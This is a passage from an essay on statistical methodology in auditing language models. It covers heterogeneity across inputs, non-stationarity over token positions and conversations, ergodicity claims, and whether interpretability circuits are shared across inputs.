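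In the earlier example, an auditor finds a 1% failure rate on 1,000 inputs. The total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 whether every input fails with probability 0.01 or ten inputs always fail and the rest never do. The variance comes entirely from sampling in the first case and entirely from differences between inputs in the second. The auditor can't distinguish the two cases with one run per input, but can with two. If all inputs are alike, each fails twice with probability 0.01², so the auditor should expect about 0.1 double failures among the 1,000 inputs. If ten inputs always fail, there will be ten. Homogeneity is therefore easy to test here, at least roughly, and it is violated whenever some questions are harder than others.

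Some comparisons come closer to homogeneity than others. When Wang subtracted one model's score from another's on the same questions, much of the difference in difficulty cancelled out. On a mathematics test of 500 questions, the standard error due to differences between questions was typically less than half of that due to sampling. Pairing scores resembles subtracting each person's own mean. The gap between two models may therefore hold for single questions better than either model's score does.

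Paraphrases make it less clear what the individual is. Wang counts prompt formatting as an additional source of noise around one question, which treats the question as the individual and its wordings as occasions. Suppose a model always answers correctly on three of a question's five wordings and always fails on the other two. If the question is the individual, the model has a 60% chance of success and behaves erratically. If each wording is a separate input, the model is consistent. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different remedies. A developer who accepted the second could look for what the two failing wordings have in common.

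### How one network can treat inputs differently

Every input to a fixed language model passes through the same weights. Molenaar defined homogeneity as every person following the same dynamic model, and in that sense inputs are perfectly homogeneous. People are not known to share one set of equations with identical parameters. Even with the same weights, though, a feature can have different effects on different inputs.

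Let *f* be the model's output, and let *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on be features of the input. The local effect of *x*<sub>1</sub> is the partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>1</sub>, the rate at which the output changes when *x*<sub>1</sub> changes slightly and the other features stay the same. If *f* = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>, the effect of *x*<sub>1</sub> is 3 for every input. If *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub>, the effect of *x*<sub>1</sub> is *x*<sub>2</sub>, which depends on the input.

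| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Output *x*<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub> | Local effect of *x*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the four inputs are equally common, the average effect of *x*<sub>1</sub> is zero, and so is its correlation with the output. A researcher looking only at these two numbers would conclude that *x*<sub>1</sub> does nothing, although changing it would change the output on every input. Both numbers are also zero in any population where *x*<sub>2</sub> is distributed symmetrically around zero at every value of *x*<sub>1</sub>. If *x*<sub>2</sub> can take any value in a continuous range, changing *x*<sub>1</sub> still changes the output on almost every input.

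As an invented example, let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the amount of praise in a restaurant review, let *x*<sub>2</sub> be 1 if the writer is sincere and −1 if the writer is sarcastic, and let *f* be the model's score for how favourable the review is. Each extra unit of praise raises the score of a sincere review by 1 and lowers the score of a sarcastic one by 1. If 80% of the reviews are sincere, the average effect of praise is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is not the effect in any of the reviews. The average would be lower if the researcher collected reviews from a website where more of them are sarcastic.

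Sorting the reviews by sincerity gives an effect of 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and each value is correct for every review in its group. This is conditional equivalence in Adolf and Fried's sense, achieved here by sorting on one variable. In a real model, the effect of one feature may depend on many others, and researchers may not know which. Conditioning on the whole input always works, because the input and the weights determine the probabilities, but then each group contains only one input.

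Multiplication of this kind is common in language models. Many of them use a component called SwiGLU, which computes two lists of numbers from the same activations and multiplies them entry by entry. Attention also multiplies, since it weights information from each token by a number that depends on the tokens. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze one factor in each product at the value it takes for a given input. The whole network then becomes a set of matrices, one for each input token, that reproduces the model's output for that input with a relative error of about one in a million. The matrices differ for every input, so Golden had to recompute them each time.

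These matrices are not ordinary derivatives, as the product example shows. The derivatives of *x*<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub> are *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>. Multiplying each by its own variable and adding the results gives 2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, twice the output. Freezing *x*<sub>2</sub> leaves a function linear in *x*<sub>1</sub> with coefficient *x*<sub>2</sub>, which gives the right output. Freezing *x*<sub>1</sub> instead would also give the right output, but would attribute everything to *x*<sub>2</sub>. Golden's matrices are therefore accurate for the input they come from, but they are not the only ones that fit it, and Golden says they do not hold even for nearby inputs. They show that a fixed network can amount to a different linear calculation for each input. They do not show that each input has its own mechanism, since one description, "multiply the two features",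 covers all four rows of the table.

### Texts and their token positions

A text resembles a psychological time series more closely than a single answer does, because its tokens come in order and the model computes activations at each one. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these activations are stationary in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using many passages from a large collection of text.

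The researchers first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. At a given position, they took activations from many texts, scaled them to equal length and measured how evenly these spread over different directions. If the directions have shares λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on, adding up to 1, the effective number of dimensions is

*d* = 1 / (λ<sub>1</sub>² + λ<sub>2</sub>² + …)

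Four equal shares give *d* = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/0.52, or about 1.9. In both models, *d* rose steadily with position. Shuffling the positions within each text, which keeps the activations but removes their order, made *d* nearly constant.

They also compared the activations at each token with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary process, the similarity would depend only on the distance between the two tokens, but here it also depended on the tokens' position in the text. Together, the two results are direct evidence against stationarity. Lubana and colleagues also report that a context of 500 tokens explains up to 80% of the variance in the next activation. This shows strong dependence on the past, but a stationary process can have that too.

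Part of this non-stationarity is unsurprising, since later tokens have more context than earlier ones. It matters because some interpretability tools assume stationarity. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Lubana and colleagues show that its training objective implicitly assumes that features are independent across positions and follow the same distribution at every position. They built an alternative that separates what the context predicts from what is new at each token.

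A tool can have a good average score and still misdescribe a particular input. On average error, the alternative did about as well as the best ordinary sparse autoencoder: 0.139 against 0.152 on stories, 0.139 for both on web text, and 0.152 against 0.149 on computer code. The two differed on individual sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb but readers first take it for a noun. In sentences like this, the ordinary features grouped the words according to the misleading reading, while the context-based part of the alternative recovered the correct one.

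Lubana and colleagues calculated *d* across texts at a fixed position, so *d* cannot show whether texts differ from one another. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) examined homogeneity across texts in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*. For each short excerpt, they found the 1,000 most similar activations in a reference set of 15,000 and estimated how many dimensions that neighbourhood had. The estimates varied widely within every layer they examined in three models. Linguistic features such as sentence length and verb structure predicted about 25% to 55% of the variation, most of it in the middle layers.

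Part of the difference between texts is thus systematic, and a researcher could control for it. The rest includes unexplained differences and estimation error. The estimates are also less individual than they may appear, because each describes a neighbourhood containing one-fifteenth of the reference set. The model could still perform different computations on two inputs in similar neighbourhoods.

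### Does path dependence make a model non-ergodic?

Marín (2025), in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, claims to prove that language models are non-ergodic. Marín defines ergodicity in the usual way, as equality between averages over time and averages across an ensemble, and argues that language models violate it because every token changes the probabilities of all later tokens. For example, a story's opening limits which characters and events can plausibly follow.

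It doesn't. Imagine a generator with two words, A and B, that repeats the previous word 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time. Its next word depends heavily on its history. If a text begins with A, the probability of an A after *n* further words is

½ + ½ × 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a generator writes only the words A and B, and at each step it repeats the previous word with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The probability that a later word matches the first is 0.9 after one step, about 0.55 after ten and almost exactly 0.5 after fifty. In the long run, any single text contains half As and half Bs, the same proportions found across many texts at a late position. The process is therefore ergodic, even though it is path-dependent. Ergodicity fails when the influence of the starting point never fades. If the generator never switched, for example, every text would repeat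 a single word, and no text would match the average across texts.

Actual language models have far more possible histories, but the same reasoning applies. A simple case is the *n*-gram model, which chooses each token based on the previous few. As *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) explains, the frequencies in a single text from such a model converge to a fixed distribution if every context can eventually lead to every other and the process does not cycle with a fixed period. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account. The paper treats the entire contents of the window as the model's current state, so the next state depends only on the current one. If the model keeps generating and drops the oldest token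 whenever the window is full, the process has the same long-run distribution whatever the prompt was.

This theorem refutes Marín's inference, but it matters little in practice. Zekri and colleagues tested a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a standard temperature, the model took about 300 steps to reach its long-run distribution. At a low temperature, it had not reached it after a million. For a model the size of GPT-3, their general bound guarantees convergence only after more than 10<sup>9,600</sup> tokens. The true time could be much shorter, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the prompt's influence to fade within a 500-word answer.

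Marín also mentions a better argument. In physics, a system can count as non-ergodic if it changes too slowly for anyone to watch it pass through all its states. By that standard, language models probably are non-ergodic over texts of normal length, since a model that begins a story about a shipwreck will probably still be writing about the sea some pages later. Showing this would require comparing statistics within single long continuations with statistics across many prompts. Marín instead tested path dependence with 30 school mathematics questions and three small models, measuring how much the solutions changed when the answer options were reordered. This test measures sensitivity to the input, and because the answers were random samples, two solutions would differ somewhat even with the options in the same order.

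*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) uses "non-ergodic" in a sense closer to psychology's. It describes a non-ergodic process as a mixture of ergodic components, with one component generating each sequence. For example, someone might draw a coin from a bag of unequally biased coins and toss it repeatedly. Tossing that coin more times will never reveal the average bias of the coins in the bag. Here non-ergodicity comes from stable differences between cases, as it does with people, and no toss affects later ones.

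Whether a language model counts as ergodic can even depend on how its text ends. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that a model which stops for good after an end-of-text token must be non-ergodic, because no other state is reachable from there. Zekri and colleagues let generation continue indefinitely and get an ergodic process. This choice of convention can change the same network's classification, but it has no bearing on whether the network's answers are safe.

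### Conversations and their turns

Conversations last long enough for changes during them to matter in practice. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed pre-written conversations to Google's Gemma 3 27B and checked at successive turns whether the direction still separated true answers from false ones.

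The direction remained fairly reliable for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. In one conversation, the assistant made increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally described itself as a god. By the end, the activations for false answers about chakras lay on the "true" side. The model's own accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78% without the conversation to zero with it, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. So a conversation can be close to stationary for one kind of question and far from stationary for another.

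The activations also changed differently from one conversation to another. When two simulated models argued about whether they were conscious, the activations switched back and forth with the role the model was playing. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun caused hardly any change. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, many of them written to provoke unusual behaviour, so the results show that such reversals can happen but give little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

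The experiment also used a method that is impossible with people. If a psychologist asks someone the same question every hour, the repetition may change the answers. Lampinen and colleagues could append a question to a conversation at any turn, record the activations, and then return to the original conversation without the question in it.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Auditors have several advantages over psychologists. They can copy a conversation and rerun it. They can also delete a sentence from an input, change a name or alter an activation, and observe the effect on that same input. Developers can read every weight, and the weights are the same for all inputs. In psychology, ergodicity would let researchers use data about many people in place of hard-to-collect data about one person. Auditors can often collect data about a single case directly.

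Another difference is that a single forward pass contains no time series. Once the input is fixed, each activation at a given layer and token has practically the same value on every rerun. The layers run in sequence, but they use different weights, so they don't count as repeated observations. The within-individual term in the covariance formula is therefore zero, and any correlation between two activations across inputs comes only from differences between inputs. Typing speed and errors can be correlated in one direction across people and in the other within a person, but two activations have no correlation within a single input. The relevant test for a single input is to change one of the activations and see what happens.

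Defining a population is harder for auditors than for psychologists. Psychologists may sample people badly, but they can say who belongs to the population of adults in the Netherlands. Nobody can say in the same way which inputs belong to the population for a language model. Wang describes test questions as a sample from an "unobservable" population. A developer could use last month's traffic as the reference population, but next month's users may ask different things, and an attacker will choose inputs because they are unusual. An average over inputs therefore depends on which inputs someone decides to include, as the average effect of praise did in the restaurant reviews.

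### Which arguments need ergodicity

A few inferences about language models do require ergodicity or something close to it. Someone who generalizes from one very long transcript to transcripts in general assumes that variation over time within one case resembles variation across cases. Someone who calibrates a probe on the opening turns of conversations and applies it to the fortieth turn assumes stationarity, at least for the property the probe detects. The results on token positions and conversations are good reasons to check these assumptions.

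Most of the problems with averages in audits require only that inputs differ in the relevant respect. An average effect misdescribes single inputs if the effect varies between them, and a failure rate does so if *p*(*x*) varies. Neither point depends on time, path dependence or the long-run behaviour of generated text. For an input and its repeated samples, stationarity normally holds by design, so calling the process non-ergodic only means that the distribution of samples differs between inputs, which "heterogeneity" would describe more clearly.

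The weaker premise is also easier to test, and it can be true of one property of a model and false of another. For example, a model might refuse one kind of request at the same rate however it is worded, while the components that produce the refusal vary from prompt to prompt. How much idiographic work an audit needs depends on how large these differences are and whether they can be predicted from a short description of the input.

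## Whether different inputs use the same circuit

Researchers can test for homogeneity inside a model by extracting a circuit for each input, or each kind of input, and comparing the circuits. If every addition problem gives the same circuit, a finding about the average circuit also describes how the model solves each problem. The results so far depend on how finely researchers divide the network into parts and on how much of the difference between circuits is measurement error.

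### Scoring a component on one input

Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". To find which components matter, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on this sentence and on a corrupted version that swaps the names, so that the right answer becomes "Tom", and save the activations. They then run the original sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the one from the corrupted run. If the model's preference shifts towards "Tom", the component carried information about which name to choose.

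Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score of a component *e* essentially as

*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) = *Y*(*x*, *M*<sub>e</sub>(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*<sub>e</sub>(*x*))

where *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the corrupted one, *M*<sub>e</sub> is the component's activation, and *Y* measures the answer, for instance by how strongly the model prefers "Anna" to "Tom". The same formula works for an edge, a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Strictly speaking, the score belongs to a pair of inputs, because a different corrupted sentence can give a different number.

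Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the score by multiplying the change in a component's activation by the gradient, the rate at which *Y* changes with that activation. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for all components.

The approximation fails where *Y* is flat. Suppose a component's activation *a* is 3 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one, and *Y* equals *a* up to a maximum of 1. Patching lowers *Y* from 1 to 0, so the exact score is −1. But the gradient at *a* = 3 is zero, so EAP gives 0. A refinement, EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input. With five points at *a* = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0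 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, which is much closer to the exact score.

### From single inputs to a task circuit

Most researchers then average the scores over all the examples of a task and keep the top-ranked edges. They usually choose the smallest set of edges that reproduces most of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80% (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*).

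Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extract a circuit from each input before combining the circuits, which is the order Molenaar recommended for studying people. Each input's circuit is the *K*% of components that score highest on that input. The task circuit contains every component that appears in at least a fraction *P* of these circuits.

Averaging and counting can give different answers. Suppose component A scores 1 on 30% of inputs and 0 on the rest, while component B scores 0.25 on every input. Averaging ranks A (0.30) above B (0.25), although A does nothing on most inputs. Counting with *P* = 50% drops A and keeps B, provided that 0.25 puts B in the top *K*% on most inputs. But the task circuit then omits a component that is essential for 30% of the inputs.

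To measure how well the task circuit describes single inputs, Li and Subramani calculate

Reuse@*P* = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>i</sub> |*S*<sub>P</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub>| / |*C*<sub>i</sub>|

where *C*<sub>i</sub> is the circuit of input *i*, *S*<sub>P</sub> is the task circuit, and the vertical bars count components. If the task circuit includes 8 of the 10 components in one input's circuit and 6 of the 10 in another's, reuse is 70%. If each input used a random tenth of the network, hardly any component would appear in half of the per-input circuits, and reuse at *P* = 50% would be practically zero.

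### Blocks recur, neurons mostly do not

Li and Subramani tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They divided each model into components in two ways. In the coarse division, each component is an attention head or an MLP block, which is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In the fine division, each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP block is a separate component.

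| *K* = 10%, *P* = 50% | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Components in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

RelP, or relevance patching, also approximates activation patching but uses different rules for the backward calculation. Under both EAP-IG and RelP, inputs for the same task use mostly the same heads and blocks but hardly any of the same neurons. Reuse falls when a component must appear in more of the inputs' circuits to count as shared. Under EAP-IG, average reuse of heads and blocks falls to 38.5% when a component must appear in every circuit. For neurons, reuse is close to zero once a neuron must appear in 85% of the circuits.

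These results are compatible because two inputs can depend on the same MLP block but use different neurons within it. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. High reuse of blocks is also nearly unavoidable in this model, which has only 26 of them. A circuit made of the top 10% of its 234 components has 24 components, and under EAP-IG an average of 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two sets of 20 or more blocks drawn from the same 26 must overlap heavily. This explanation applies less well to the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads made up between half and three-quarters of the task circuits.

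The specificity gap in the table shows that the coarse circuits are not always specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani set the activations in a task's own circuit to zero and recorded how much accuracy the model lost on that task. They then did the same with each of the other five tasks' circuits and subtracted the average of those losses on the original task from the first loss. With circuits made of heads and blocks, removing the circuit for addition or science questions typically did no more damage to that task than removing a different task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text.

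A component used in every task will also recur across the inputs of any one task. Much of the reuse of heads and blocks comes from such components, so high reuse is weak evidence that the inputs share a mechanism specific to the task. Auditors who find the same blocks active on every harmful answer should first check whether those blocks are equally active on harmless answers.

Neuron circuits have the opposite weakness. They are specific to their task, but the task circuit leaves out most of the neurons in each input's circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, a task circuit contained 2,242 recurring neurons on average, about 1% of the total. Across the five models, switching off the recurring neurons lowered accuracy more than switching off an equal number of other neurons, and the difference was about half of the original accuracy. Most tasks thus seem to depend on a small set of neurons shared across inputs,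 while a much larger set changes from input to input.

IOI was an exception, since switching off its recurring neurons did not reduce accuracy. Li and Subramani examined this further in Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing the top 10% of features for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

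That conclusion needs two qualifications. Removing each example's own features took away roughly 4 to 12 times as many features as removing the common ones, so we would expect it to do more damage. The examples also contain different names. A feature that represents "Anna" will be absent from a sentence about Jack and Kelly, even if the model applies the same rule there as in a sentence about Anna. Low reuse of neurons or features may therefore reflect different content, a different rule, or both.

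### How much of the difference is measurement error

Some of the variation between per-input circuits comes from the approximations used to find them. Rerunning EAP-IG on the same pair of sentences does not reveal this error, because the result is practically the same each time. Researchers have to compare one approximation with another, or with exact patching, to detect it.

The approximations agree poorly. When Li and Subramani scored the heads and blocks on the same example with EAP-IG and RelP, the rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36, where 1 means the same order. They also compared the resulting task circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method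 altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Both methods support the contrast between blocks and neurons, but the exact membership of one input's circuit doesn't deserve much trust.

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching scores for every edge in GPT-2 small, an older model with 124 million parameters. The standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was typically about half the mean. Because the scores are exact, approximation error cannot explain this variation, although some of it may come from the choice of corrupted sentence. If scores are roughly normally distributed, such an edge has the opposite sign from its mean on only about 2% of inputs, so its effect varies mainly in size rather than direction.

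With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If EAP's errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up. In those cases, the errors raise the variance from 0.25 (0.5²) times the squared mean to more than 1 times, so over three-quarters of the variance is error. This is a rough calculation for one small model and plain EAP, and EAP-IG may do better. Still, it suggests that 3.9% understates how many neurons the inputs share, because errors can easily push a neuron in or out of the top 10%, whereas a whole block usually scores high enough to stay in.

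Averaging over many inputs reduces the error but does not remove it. Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped their data sets 100 times and extracted a new EAP-IG circuit each time. Pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, giving an average index of 0.799, which corresponds to about 89%. The two averages are not quite comparable, because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples and the paraphrase average omits one of the three tasks.

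The Jaccard index can also make small circuits look more different than they are. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits with 10 and 28 edges. Their index was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained the whole smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36. The two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well.

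Comparing circuits across two kinds of input requires a baseline for how much circuits differ when the kind of input stays the same. It also requires testing whether the differences affect what the circuits do.

### Circuits that cluster by prompt format

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that traces the circuit for one prompt from a single forward pass, without using corrupted sentences. It does this by identifying what makes each attention head attend where it does.

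A head's attention from token *d* to an earlier token *s* depends on a score, **x**<sub>d</sub><sup>T</sup>Ω**x**<sub>s</sub>, where **x**<sub>d</sub> and **x**<sub>s</sub> are the activations at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions **u**<sub>k</sub> and **v**<sub>k</sub> with strengths σ<sub>k</sub>, so that

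score = Σ<sub>k</sub> (**x**<sub>d</sub> · **u**<sub>k</sub>) σ<sub>k</sub> (**v**<sub>k</sub> · **x**<sub>s</sub>)

Since **x**<sub>d</sub> is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, each pair of an earlier component and a direction adds a specific amount to the score. Franco and colleagues call such a pair a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the head's attention and removes them, largest effect first, until attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit. ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, repeating the analysis for each head it reaches.

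Franco and colleagues traced circuits on IOI prompts with two orders of names and 15 wordings. In "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the keys to", the correct answer is Anna, the first name mentioned. If Anna handed over the keys instead, the correct answer would be Tom, the second name. They measured the Jaccard distance between each pair of circuits and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones.

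In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each order of names, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed more and smaller clusters, grouped by wording. Because the same prompts fell into different groups in the two models, an auditor could not have predicted the groups from the prompts alone.

The signals suggest that the GPT-2 clusters reflect different ways of finding the correct name. One attention head copies that name to the end of the sentence in both clusters. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, this cue cannot work, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. A researcher who compared only components would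 have concluded that the head works the same way on both kinds of prompt.

Translations show a similar pattern. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in a multilingual model, mGPT. The languages largely shared components, but many signals were specific to one language. Circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of linguistic distance. But four languages give only six pairs, and even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.83 would run from about 0.06 to 0.98.

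ACC++ does not trace why an MLP block produced a signal, so it misses much of the computation in MLP blocks, which dominated Li and Subramani's coarse circuits. Another language model labels the signals, and only 31% of those in Gemma 2 2B passed a statistical test of whether their labels fitted, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small. The clusters do not depend on these labels.

### Grouping inputs before looking for circuits

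Researchers usually check a circuit by measuring its faithfulness. They disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Rai and colleagues show that a circuit averaged across inputs can pass this check even when it combines different mechanisms.

They demonstrated this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model is given a description of which object is in which box and outputs what a given box contains. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, slightly worse than having no circuit. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. But a circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of this circuit's edges, 15% appeared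 only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness over a whole data set is therefore no evidence that all its inputs use one mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task, extracted a circuit from each variant, and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if, on another variant, it was less faithful than that variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

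| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding. If each task counted equally, the share would be about half. The differences between tasks are more informative. Every circuit for completing a sequence worked on every variant, while IOI circuits rarely transferred in both directions.

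Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit from prompts that asked about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Other failures may be too small to matter, because any shortfall beyond the noise counted as a failure. The noise estimate covered only the choice of test prompts, not the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they extracted a circuit again from resampled data. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms, because a one-way failure could mean that one variant needs the other's whole circuit plus something more.

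Rai and colleagues propose grouping inputs before extracting circuits. For each example, they list the edges that account for 99% of its total attribution score. An algorithm compresses each list to 20 numbers and groups similar examples, without using task or variant labels. The researchers then extract one circuit per group.

Clustering worked well on mixtures of different tasks, with every group containing examples from only one task. Within tasks, the algorithm largely separated the two variants for the seven pairs without transfer, and in four of these the resulting circuits were clearly faithful to different variants. Random groups showed such a difference in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also told the algorithm how many groups to find within each task, and this type of algorithm returns that many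 whether or not they exist. Clustering may therefore help an audit form hypotheses, but a transfer test has to confirm them.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against drawing strong conclusions from differences between circuits, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a single task, copying a word from earlier in a sequence (continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D"), and varied only how common the words were. They divided words into four frequency bands, added a control condition with a natural mixture of words, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

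In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, so the circuits varied systematically with the band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore also appeared between two circuits extracted from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over. In the other models, 81% to 96% carried over. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover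 at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest.

Redundancy can explain how different circuits do the same job. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is sufficient. The extraction method tests edges one at a time and drops any whose removal barely changes the output. If it tests the first edge before the second, it drops the first because the second still carries the information. It then has to keep the second. With slightly different data, the method might keep the first edge instead. The two circuits would look different, even though the model uses both edges on every input.

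To check that their tests could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to either copy a word from the prompt or look up an answer in a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. They disabled groups of components to confirm that six models used different parts of the network for these two rules. In these models, the Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

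These results weaken but do not refute Franco and colleagues' case for different mechanisms. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another. Finding clusters that match the prompt format is not enough, since the frequency bands also produced systematic differences that turned out not to matter. Different mechanisms are more plausible for name order than for word frequency, however, because the order of names changes which cues can identify the correct name, whereas the same rule can copy rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edges between components, so they would have missed cases where the same edge carries different signals, as they acknowledge. They do not claim that all variation between circuits is an artefact.

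Their evidence is also about groups of prompts. They extracted each circuit from 1,050 prompts, so the extraction could have missed a mechanism that the model uses on only a few of them. One result suggests some difference between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two higher bands reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits from the two lower bands reached 92.1% on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. They didn't find this pattern when they repeated the study with a grammar task, where transfer between bands was again high.

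### A common core with a varying periphery

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how a model forms an internal representation of a concept, regardless of what it outputs next. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They then replaced the MLP blocks with a sparse-feature approximation and, for each prompt, produced a graph of the features that raised or lowered a probe's score.

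The graphs varied between prompts but shared some features. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a randomly chosen feature. For toxicity, one of the most important features responded to insults about people's intelligence and appeared in the graphs for about half of the prompts. Another responded to strong expletives and slurs. Palit and colleagues describe this as many circuits converging on one core.

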